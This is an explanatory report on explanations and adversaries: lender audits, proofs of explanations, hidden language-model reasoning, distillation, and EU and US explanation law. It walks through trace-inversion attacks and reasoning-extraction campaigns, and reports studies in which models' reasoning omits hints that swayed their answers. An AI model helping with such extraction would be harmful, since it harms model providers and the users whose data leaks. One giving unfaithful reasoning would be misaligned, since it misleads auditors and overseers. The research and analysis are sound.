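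The other relevant task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's output for a different person. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Their average AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 when they could also see the model's raw score and all its hidden layers. That is still too unreliable to support an accusation over a single answer. The models were also small, with only five inputs.

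An auditor who wants to compare the lender's approval rates therefore mostly needs many applications, and should choose them herself. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which a company supplied a selected sample that looked fair but closely resembled its biased data. If the auditor suspects the lender of faking its answers, she needs to see inside the model.

Companies resist outside audits because these could expose trade secrets and personal data, and an auditor who has the lender's formula could leak it. Companies can also set terms that make an audit much less useful. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model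 involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

### Models simple enough to read

According to Bordt and colleagues, a regulator that wants to leave the provider no discretion has to ban black boxes and require inherently interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly. They expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings.

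The lender's example suggests some caution. Its formula has only three weights, yet the choice of reference group could still slant its SHAP values. A simple model protects people who can see the model itself. An auditor could check the three weights in a minute, but the lender can't show them to every applicant without also giving them to its rivals. (Faithful Defense gets part of the way by giving applicants true conditions without the whole model, although the lender still chooses which conditions to add.)

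Simple models may also be less accurate on harder tasks, such as reading scans. Bordt and colleagues warn that requiring simple models could hold back innovation, but they don't estimate how much less accurate these models would be.

### Proof that the explanation came from the model

Cryptography makes it possible to check an explanation without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a lender first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the lender can't later pretend that it came from different ones. Then, with each decision, the lender sends the applicant a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The applicant's computer can verify that the committed model produced both the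 decision and the explanation.

LIME relies on random variations of the applicant's record, and a lender could try many sets of variations until one produced an explanation it liked. *ExpProof* prevents this by generating the variations from two random numbers, one that the lender commits to in advance and one that the applicant supplies. The lender can also commit to LIME's settings, so it can't adjust them for a particular applicant.

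For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A lender that sent 1,000 refusals a day would need up to 25 hours of computing on a machine like the one tested, so it would have to run several proofs at once. Proofs took nearly five minutes for a variant that first searches for the decision boundary, which makes explanations more useful to people far from it. The networks had only two layers with 16 hidden units each, and rounding their weights to suit the cryptography reduced their accuracy by about 1%. Proofs for a much larger model would presumably take far longer.

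The proof also can't show that the lender chose its model and settings in good faith. A lender could commit to one of Slack and colleagues' disguised models, and every proof would still be valid, because the disguise is part of the model it committed to. Ruling that out would also require the lender to prove how it trained the model, which Yadav and colleagues leave to other research.

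## Language models that show their reasoning

A language model can explain its answers without a separate program such as SHAP. Reasoning models write out steps in ordinary prose before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace appears to show how the model reached its answer, so a service that returns it has an explanation interface, like the lender's.

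Suppose the lender uses a language model to apply its formula to applications that arrive as letters and payslips. For our applicant, the model might write: "The payslip shows €30,000, so income is 3. The applicant missed one payment, on a phone contract, and has spent two years at the address. The score is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, which is below 5, so decline." This reasoning reveals the lender's weights, its pass mark and the applicant's whole record, so it would be useful to both the rival and the nosy neighbour.

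OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold their models' reasoning text from customers. They were mainly guarding against competitors who would train their own models on it.

### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor distills a model without permission, it is a kind of model extraction, usually aimed at accuracy rather than fidelity.

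A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. If a student model is trained on our applicant's details followed by "declined", it has only that word to learn from, and countless formulas would have produced it. If the text also includes the working, the student has to predict that an income of 3 contributes 6 points and that a missed payment takes off 3, and it can reuse each of these steps for other applicants.

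Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared training a model on DeepSeek-R1's answers alone with training it on R1's reasoning as well. R1 is a Chinese model whose reasoning anyone can read, and its traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. The model they trained was a small version of Meta's Llama, which initially solved 42.1% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Training on R1's answers raised this to 44.0%, and training on its reasoning and answers raised it to 59.6%. On a programming test, both kinds of training lowered Llama's score.

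### What the companies show, and why

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw text. Its newer models show no reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. OpenAI describes much the same arrangement, as does Google's *Gemini thinking*, with summaries that customers have to switch on.

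Customers can still receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, without the key to read it. A model that works through a task over several requests needs its earlier reasoning to continue. The company can avoid storing that reasoning by giving the customer's software an encrypted block to send back with the next request.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries of the models' reasoning "for safety". Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says more specifically that the company encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation. It adds that a distilled model can inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards against misuse.

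Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges:

- DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, sought reasoning among other things. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.
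- Moonshot, with over 3.4 million, went after coding, tool use and reasoning, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.
- MiniMax, with over 13 million, went after coding and tool use.

In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' outputs.

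All of these accounts come from companies that would lose business if their models were copied, and Anthropic also uses its account to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Even so, this adversary is better documented than any of the lender's adversaries. However, MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic does not list reasoning traces among MiniMax's targets. Hiding the traces does little to stop someone who wants the code and tool calls that every customer receives.

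### Rebuilding the hidden reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hiding reasoning stops a competitor from using it. Their attacker sees only what an ordinary customer sees: his own question, the answer and perhaps a summary. He also has a public collection of questions and an open model, the surrogate, whose reasoning he can read. The attack, called trace inversion, has three stages:

1. The attacker collects the surrogate's reasoning, summarises it in the style of the target's summaries, and trains an "inversion model" to turn a question, answer and summary back into full reasoning.
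2. He sends questions to the target and has the inversion model write reasoning to fit each reply.
3. He trains his student on the reconstructed reasoning and the target's answers.

Here too, an attacker derives an explanation that the service withholds. The reconstruction only has to be something a student model can learn from, so it does not have to match what the target model wrote.

The commercial target was GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the surrogate was R1. The table shows how two student models did on MATH500 after different kinds of training.

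| What the student trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% |
| Its answers and summaries | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from its answers | 47.2% | 71.8% |
| Reasoning rebuilt from its answers and summaries | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| R1's own reasoning and answers | 59.6% | 72.2% |

Llama scored 42.1% with no extra training, 52.4% after trace inversion, and 16.4% after training directly on the same answers and summaries. Trace inversion therefore improved Llama's score by about 10 points. The 36-point gap between the two methods overstates the attack's strength because direct training lowered Llama's score. Training Llama on R1's reasoning, which the attacker already had, would have worked better than using GPT-5.4 mini at all.

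Qwen, a small model from Alibaba, gained about four points more from trace inversion than from R1's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect the attack to bring the largest gains when the target is far better than any open model. The companies worry about that case, but this experiment didn't test it.

A test with R1 as the target shows more clearly what hiding the reasoning achieves, because R1's real reasoning was available for comparison. This time the surrogate was a much weaker model. On MATH500, Qwen scored 71.8% with reconstructed reasoning and 72.2% with real reasoning, while Llama scored 50.2% and 59.6%. On JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics problems, Qwen scored 36.3% with reconstructed reasoning and 43.7% with real reasoning, while Llama scored about the same with both. Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered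 the attacker's scores by between zero and about nine points.

Withholding the summaries too would hinder an attacker a little more, but every honest customer would also lose them. In the attack on GPT-5.4 mini, withholding them lowered the MATH500 scores by about five points for Llama and four for Qwen.

Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, also compared training materials, using open models as targets. Their results imply that, averaged over several tests, a student trained on answers alone scored a little under half as well as one trained on full reasoning. Using either summaries or trace inversion raised this to nearly 80%. The summaries were far more useful here than GPT-5.4 mini's were to Zhang and colleagues, so their value to a competitor seems to depend considerably on how the company writes them. Lu and colleagues also got the models to write out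 their reasoning in the visible reply, and training on that text gave 97% of the benefit. They didn't try this on commercial services, which have other defences.

Hiding reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it, and the attack is cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 10,000 requests to GPT-5.4 mini would cost $173. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so its owner could send 10,000 requests without using any account twice. But Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 requests to 80.8% with 15,000, so limiting volume and checking who opens an account have some effect.

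### The customer who publishes a log

In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that distillation attacks don't typically put average users at risk, because the danger falls on model developers and service providers. That describes the attacks fairly, but the defence against them created a risk for users.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reported in August that the encrypted blocks were not tied to one session, user or model, so outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning. The researchers recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from 315,320 blocks that people had posted publicly.

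Developers often share logs of their sessions. Suppose a programmer at the lender posts one to ask why an application failed. She deletes our applicant's name and income from the visible text, but the model repeated both in its reasoning, which is stored in a block she can't read. She may not know the details are there, and she can't remove them from the block. If the reasoning had been in plain text, she could have found and deleted them.

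In their threat model, the companies were protecting the model's abilities from competitors. They left out the customer who publishes a log and the people whose details it contains. A lender would make the same mistake if it encrypted its explanations to keep them from rivals and then assumed the encrypted files were safe to share.

The visible text in these logs leaked private information too, not just the encrypted blocks. In a scan of real user sessions, Panfilov and colleagues counted 704 private items in the recovered reasoning. Of these, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so even a careful customer could not have found them. Most of the others were apparently visible there, so the additional leakage from the reasoning was much smaller than the total.

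All the affected companies acknowledged the report, and Panfilov and colleagues say the attacks no longer work. Anthropic now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. The check applies to all accounts on its two newest models, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several others. On some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or one linked to it. Anthropic says this helps keep a shared or leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside.

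OpenAI removes reasoning that a customer moves to another organisation, another family of models or a less capable model. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes reasoning if the customer has edited the earlier conversation. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar rule, which ties each block of reasoning to one conversation, model and project.

These checks inconvenience some honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its early parts, and Anthropic's check treats this as tampering. Developers can have the affected blocks dropped, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. The checks don't remove anything from logs already online. Panfilov and colleagues advise people to delete the blocks before sharing a log, and to assume that any secrets in logs they have already posted are exposed.

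### Whether the reasoning is a true account

When a model's reasoning is hidden, how much customers lose depends partly on whether that reasoning faithfully explains the answer. Its advantage over post-hoc explanations such as SHAP values is that the model writes it before answering and can use it to answer.

The reasoning can still leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note saying that the answer is B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning never mentions the note, the explanation is incomplete. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that leading reasoning models often fail to mention hints that influenced them. At the lender, a file might contain a note that the applicant is a friend of the manager, and the model could approve the loan because of the note but write only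 about income.

One example of the reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues recovered raises a similar doubt, because the model stated the answer before it started any working. The steps that followed may have been a justification rather than the way it found the answer. A single example can't show how common this is.

Trace inversion shows how little a reader can tell from the text alone about how a model reached its answer. The inversion model writes fluent steps that lead to the target's answer, although the target never wrote them. In one test, Llama scored higher on MATH500 after training on reconstructed reasoning (62.0%) than after training on R1's real reasoning (59.6%). Zhang and colleagues think this is because real reasoning contains dead ends, which the reconstructions leave out. A tidy account may therefore be more useful for training a model but less accurate as a record of what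 the target did.

Asking the model for its reasons in the chat is not a reliable substitute. When Lu and colleagues asked an open model to repeat its reasoning in its reply, the two texts scored only 0.13 for overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The model also had instructions to protect its reasoning, which probably lowered the score.)

An incomplete trace is still useful to someone looking for faults. If the lender's model writes that an applicant may soon go on maternity leave, an auditor has a strong reason to investigate. But the auditor can't conclude that the model ignored the applicant's sex just because the trace contains no such statement. An incomplete trace is less useful to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused, because she needs all the reasons.

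### What people lose when reasoning is hidden

Customers pay for reasoning they can't see, because Anthropic and Google both charge for the full text however short the summary is. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching his own session logs for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

For many questions, seeing only a summary of the model's reasoning matters little. The answer to a mathematics problem, for example, usually includes a worked solution. It matters more when a model acts for someone, such as by editing files, and that person wants to know why it changed the wrong one. Google recommends reading the summaries to understand such failures, but Panfilov and colleagues found that the hidden text was roughly five times as long as the summary, so the summary leaves out a good deal. A customer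 who asks for the rest may look like a distiller, and Anthropic warns that some of its models might refuse such requests.

A lender that rents a language model receives only a summary and a locked block, so it can show an auditor nothing more than it shows applicants, a problem that did not arise with its formula. The provider could also slant the summary, and the auditor would be unable to tell. She could still test the model's decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. According to McCanna, Anthropic's documentation offered full reasoning to customers with an enterprise agreement, which suggests that a company can make exceptions for particular recipients.

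The lender could instead run an open model on its own computers. Unlike OpenAI's hosted models, its open models give access to their full reasoning, and the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services can return it. The lender could then keep the reasoning for its auditor, but it would have to protect the applicants' details in that new record. It might also have to accept a less capable model.

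Researchers depend on open models for the same reason. Lu and colleagues used only open models in their experiments because the large companies' terms restrict extracting outputs and using them to train competing models. Open models are good for studying how reasoning works in general, but a fault in a commercial model may not appear in an open one. Panfilov and colleagues say the recovered traces briefly let outsiders check long-standing theories about how commercial models reason, including how they reason about the graders that score them. The repairs that protected users' logs also ended this access. Panfilov and colleagues would like a broad community to have access to the reasoning, so that oversight isn't left to a few people inside the companies, and they consider whether companies should encrypt the reasoning at all an open question.

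## What the law says must be explained and may be withheld

An AI company can largely decide how much of a model's reasoning its customers see. A lender has less choice, because European and American law both entitle rejected applicants to an explanation, even if the lender is worried about adversaries. A few other laws allow or require a company to withhold an explanation because the person receiving it may be an adversary.

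### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data that companies hold about them. If a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

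A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency had told CK only a score and that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it, yet this information suggested that her credit was very good. The agency challenged the order, arguing that trade secrets protected anything more. An Austrian court found the agency's disclosure inadequate in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK went to court again.

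The second Austrian court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed:

- the data about CK that went into the score
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different answers count the same
- a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

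This list guards well against one adversary, an agency that gives a false account of its own decisions. But it would also reveal the formula to any rival of the agency who asked about his own score, and it could reveal other people's scores to CK.

### What counts as an explanation in Europe

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, and the person must be able to tell which of her data it used. Sending her a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either.

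A company cannot refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its system is too complicated. A lender that rents a language model and sees only summaries of its reasoning would therefore still owe its applicants an explanation. The explanation must also describe the calculation the company actually used, not a simplified one. If the score that the agency sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency had to explain the difference.

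The Court also suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, such as our applicant's €35,000. It was only a suggestion, though, and the Court left room for other forms. (It did not consider the argument by Bordt and colleagues that explanations produced after the fact cannot serve the law's aims.)

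Lawyers' summaries of the ruling differ. According to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) advises them to explain the algorithm but not disclose it. The CMS reading fits the judgment better, because the Court repeated official guidance that companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

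### Trade secrets go to a court or an authority

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this rule because a country cannot decide the result of every case in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant receives. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company should not refuse all information because of these concerns.

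So the lender has to show its formula to an official and argue that the applicant can manage without it, rather than declare the formula secret and send nothing. The official becomes another recipient in the lender's threat model, but a fairly safe one, because staff at data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy.

The lender also needs to have a trade secret in the first place. EU law sets three conditions:

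- people in the trade do not generally know the information and cannot readily get it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

A lender that returned the gradient with every refusal would probably fail the first and last tests, because its formula would be readily accessible and it would not have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even if a lender returns only decisions, a rival can work out the formula from about 30 applications, and might argue that this makes it readily accessible. Limits on repeated applications would help the lender answer that argument, because they are evidence of reasonable steps.

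The GDPR has no specific exception for information that would help people game a decision. Suppose a lender wants to hide how many years at an address are enough, because applicants could enter a false number. It would have to justify this by citing trade secrets or other people's rights, or find a national law that allows it. It is unclear whether an authority would accept the argument. The lender has stronger grounds for objecting when the same person asks every week, since the preamble describes access as a right to exercise "at reasonable intervals". But that wouldn't stop a rival who recruits a different person for each request.

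### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a company bases a decision on a listed high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

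Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Article 86 could still matter if a member of the lender's staff read each score and made the final decision, because the refusal might then not count as automated. But the Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it, so Article 86 would matter in fewer of these cases. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch programme on the algorithmic society, also expect Article 86 to have limited practical effect.

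It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The new date for credit assessment and the other uses on the same list is 2 December 2027, which is also listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

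The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not the chapter that contains Article 86. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore existed since August 2026, but the classification it depends on has not yet taken effect. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, which already exists. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The lender's argument seems stronger, but the amendment does not resolve the conflict.

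Another change may matter more to the lender. If a high-risk system is already in use before the rules for such systems take effect, the Act generally applies to its operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that kept its old formula might therefore never have to answer a request under Article 86, though the GDPR has no similar exemption for older systems. This gives the lender a reason to keep a model that nobody can explain.

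### Refusal notices in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Unlike the GDPR's right, this duty also covers decisions that people make themselves. Waiting for a request helps protect against the letter thief, because a notice without reasons reveals little.

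America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes a rule that a lender cannot explain an adverse action merely by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low. A notice that said only "You scored 4 and needed 5" would therefore be unlawful, even if it were true.

American law strictly requires lenders to name the factors behind a refusal but requires little detail about them. The CFPB's official commentary does not let a lender leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of a car. If one fact led to automatic refusal, the lender has to name that fact.

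The reasons must also relate only to factors that the system scored. Faithful Defense could conflict with this rule because it adds true conditions to an explanation. A US notice that mentioned the age of the 20-year-old in the earlier example would probably break the rule, because age played no part in the decision. Extra conditions about scored factors would be safer, as long as the notice did not present them as principal reasons.

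The commentary also limits the choice of reference group. It allows a lender to compare an applicant with all applicants, which puts income first, or with people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. Suppose people in the second group average €30,000 in income, half a missed payment and one year at their address, for a score of 5. Compared with them, our applicant loses nothing on income, loses 1.5 points for her missed payment and gains half a point for her address. The lender could then give the missed payment as its only reason. Either letter would be lawful, but she would learn that a higher income might help only if the lender compared her with all applicants. A lender that compared her with approved customers on the same income would have a weaker legal case, because any other method must produce results substantially similar to those of one of the two accepted comparisons.

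### Which American guidance still stands

The CFPB once gave more specific advice to lenders that use AI. In a 2022 circular, it told them that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned them that in many circumstances they could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

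In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its circulars on complex algorithms (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*) and sample forms (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

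The withdrawal left in place the statute and Regulation B, which require lenders to give accurate reasons. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from a consumer law centre, points out that the withdrawal notice did not question the documents' conclusions. But an applicant whose lender blames a complicated model can no longer cite the 2022 circular as the regulator's current view, and has to argue from the regulation itself.

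The CFPB then amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. None of the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns refusal notices, but one makes the notices less useful. The regulation no longer supports claims of disparate impact, where a rule treats everyone alike on paper but puts one group at a disadvantage. An applicant may still learn that her short residence counted against her, but she will find it harder to argue under Regulation B that this penalises some groups more than others.

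### Laws that name an adversary

Three other European rules allow or require withholding information because of what a particular reader might do with it. Two govern online platforms and would not apply to the lender's refusal letters, but they show how lawmakers have handled the same problem.

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 obliges marketplaces, comparison sites and search engines to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. If the lender offers loans through a comparison site, the site might have to tell it that interest rates and customer reviews count most. Under Article 5(6), the site does not have to disclose its algorithms, or information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. It could keep quiet about how it detects fake reviews, because a lender that knew might push an expensive loan to the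 top. It probably could not conceal that reviews matter at all, since a general worry about manipulation falls short of reasonable certainty. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.)

The Digital Services Act obliges sites that host other people's content to give specific reasons when they remove or restrict a post. Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the Act's preamble associates with bots and fake accounts. A social network that deletes 10,000 copies of an advertisement for a fake loan owes the sender no reasons, and doesn't have to show that the sender would use them to get past its filter. But if the filter mistakes an honest lender's campaign for spam, the exception does not legally apply. The network will not realise this, and the lender will get no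 reasons that might help it object.

Money laundering law goes furthest in restricting what firms may explain. Article 39 of the EU's 2015 directive forbids banks and other financial firms to tell a customer that they have reported him, or that they are or may be analysing his case for money laundering. The ban is meant to stop a customer from moving his money or destroying evidence after a warning, but it applies even if nobody shows that he would. The British ban is slightly narrower, since tipping off in the regulated sector is an offence only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation.

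| Rule | Adversary | How certain the harm must be | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | None in particular; the concern is trade secrets and other people's data | The explanation is likely to infringe someone's rights | An authority or court decides what to withhold |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5(6) | Anyone who would manipulate search results | Reasonable certainty of deceiving or harming consumers | The platform may withhold that information |
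| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Sender of deceptive bulk advertising | No separate proof, once the content fits the description | The site may give no reasons at all |
| Money-laundering directive, Article 39 | The customer under suspicion | No proof of harm | The firm must not reveal the report or analysis |

The ban on tipping off is the only one of the three likely to affect the lender's own letters. If the lender normally gives detailed reasons but sends suspects a letter without any, the missing reasons would tip them off. The lender can't make up a reason either. When a suspect also scores below 5, the lender can truthfully send him the usual explanation of his score. When suspicion is the only ground for refusal, the lender would need neutral wording that it also uses in other cases, such as when it can't confirm somebody's identity. The directive allows firms to inform the authorities,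 so someone outside the firm can still check what happened.

### What the lender has to send

No single output from the lender clearly satisfies both a GDPR request and the US notice requirement. The table gives the most likely result for each, assuming the lender refused our applicant automatically.

| Explanation | Request under the GDPR | US notice |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Probably not enough; it does not explain her result | Not enough; it does not pick out her main reasons |
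| SHAP values | Possibly enough, if the lender explains the numbers in words | Enough, if the lender names the main factors in words |
| Counterfactual of €35,000 | Probably enough, if the lender also lists the data it used | Not enough; it leaves out the missed payment |
| Rule with three conditions | Possibly enough, though the lender did not decide by this rule | Probably enough, if it is clear which factors mattered most |
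| Global surrogate | Not enough; it is not the procedure the lender applied | Not enough; it does not give her actual reasons |
| Plain reasons | Doubtful; they leave out her address and give no amounts | Enough |

The counterfactual and the plain reasons fail in opposite ways, so the lender could combine them. It could tell her that it considered her income, payment record and time at her address, that her income and a missed payment counted most against her, and that it would have approved her with an income of €35,000 and no other change. That would probably satisfy the law in both places. An American lender could leave out the income figure, which gives a rival a point on the approval line to use in copying the formula.

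If a member of staff had made the final decision and Article 86 applied, the European letter would also have to explain what part the model played. It might not have to mention the €35,000, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling interprets the GDPR, not the AI Act. BEUC argues that the same standard should apply to both laws and has asked for official guidelines on Article 86.

The Court also did not settle how precise the figure has to be. Its suggestion refers to the extent of a change, so "a higher income" is probably too vague, but "about €5,000 more" might be acceptable. It also did not decide which of several possible counterfactuals a company should give. The lender could mention €35,000 and leave out the two extra years at her address, which would protect better against gaming but be less useful to her.

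## Choosing what to disclose, worked through

The law sets a minimum for the lender's letters, but the lender may add more, and it also has to decide what its staff, auditor and developers see. The argument for leaving something out of an explanation has three premises:

- The explanation contains something an attacker needs.
- The attacker can't get it another way.
- Leaving it out costs honest recipients less than the harm it prevents.

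### The argument for withholding

The lender's gradient is the list of weights, which is what a rival needs, but it is useless to someone who wants to find out who was in the training data. For more complicated models, the lender has to measure how much extra information an explanation leaks. Some explanations are little help to an attacker. Pixel-level LIME and SHAP values, for example, failed to guide attempts to copy image classifiers.

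Attackers who want to copy or fool a model can often get what they need without the system's explanations. A rival can work out the lender's formula from about 30 decisions given without explanations, and a malware author can compute SHAP values on a detector he trained himself. But an attacker who wants personal data may have no other source. The letter thief learns our applicant's income from her SHAP values, and he couldn't have learned it by submitting applications in his own name, however many he sent.

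There is very little evidence on what honest people lose when an explanation is missing, so a lender has to make its own estimate. Suppose that adding the income figure to its letters helps 200 honest applicants a year to reapply successfully, and that the lender earns €300 on each loan, or €60,000 in total. Suppose the figure also leads five people to forge payslips and get loans they never repay, at a loss of €6,000 each, or €30,000 in total. The lender should then include the figure, even before counting what the 200 applicants gain. If it didn't check payslips and 40 people lied about their income, it would lose €240,000, and it should either leave the figure out or start checking.

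### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it (Hall, Mundahl and Park, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, 2025). On this view, a loan rule that works only while applicants don't know it is a bad rule. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies a similar principle to machine learning and concludes that keeping a design secret gains little, because an insider can leak a model and an outsider can reverse-engineer a device that contains it.

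Hall and colleagues object to making secrecy the main protection, but they accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, and they don't conclude that everyone should publish everything. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two tests for a reasonable secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. A password passes both tests, but the lender's formula fails both because a rival can extract it, and a new formula trained on the same customers would have much the same weights.

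The principle helps less when the secret is itself the thing to be protected. Our applicant's payment record isn't part of the system's design, and she can't replace it after a leak, so the lender has good reason to keep it from strangers. The rival wants the formula itself, which no design can protect once the rival knows it.

Gaming is a harder case. Hall and colleagues point out that people who know which measure decides an outcome will adjust it, and it then stops measuring what it should. They know of no good parallel in computer security, where publishing a sound design doesn't make it less useful. Years at address may predict repayment only while few applicants lie about it. Leaving the figure out of the letter delays the problem for the lender, but Kerckhoffs's principle still suggests that checking what applicants say about their address is the better remedy.

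### The procedure

The lender can decide what to disclose in this order:

1. List the recipients and what each needs to do with an explanation.
2. List the assets, the adversaries and the ways each adversary could get an explanation.
3. Strike out any signal that helps an adversary more than it helps the recipient.
4. Restore whatever the law requires.
5. Add controls for the risks that remain.
6. Test the result.
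7. Decide which events will trigger a review.

The lender checks the law after striking items out because the law can require it to disclose something risky. The lender then knows that this item needs a control.

The applicant needs to find mistakes, contest the decision and learn what to change. The loan officer answers her questions and corrects her record. The auditor looks for discrimination and slanted explanations, and the developer looks for faults in the model.

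| Adversary | What he wants | How he gets an explanation | What helps him most |
|---|---|---|---|
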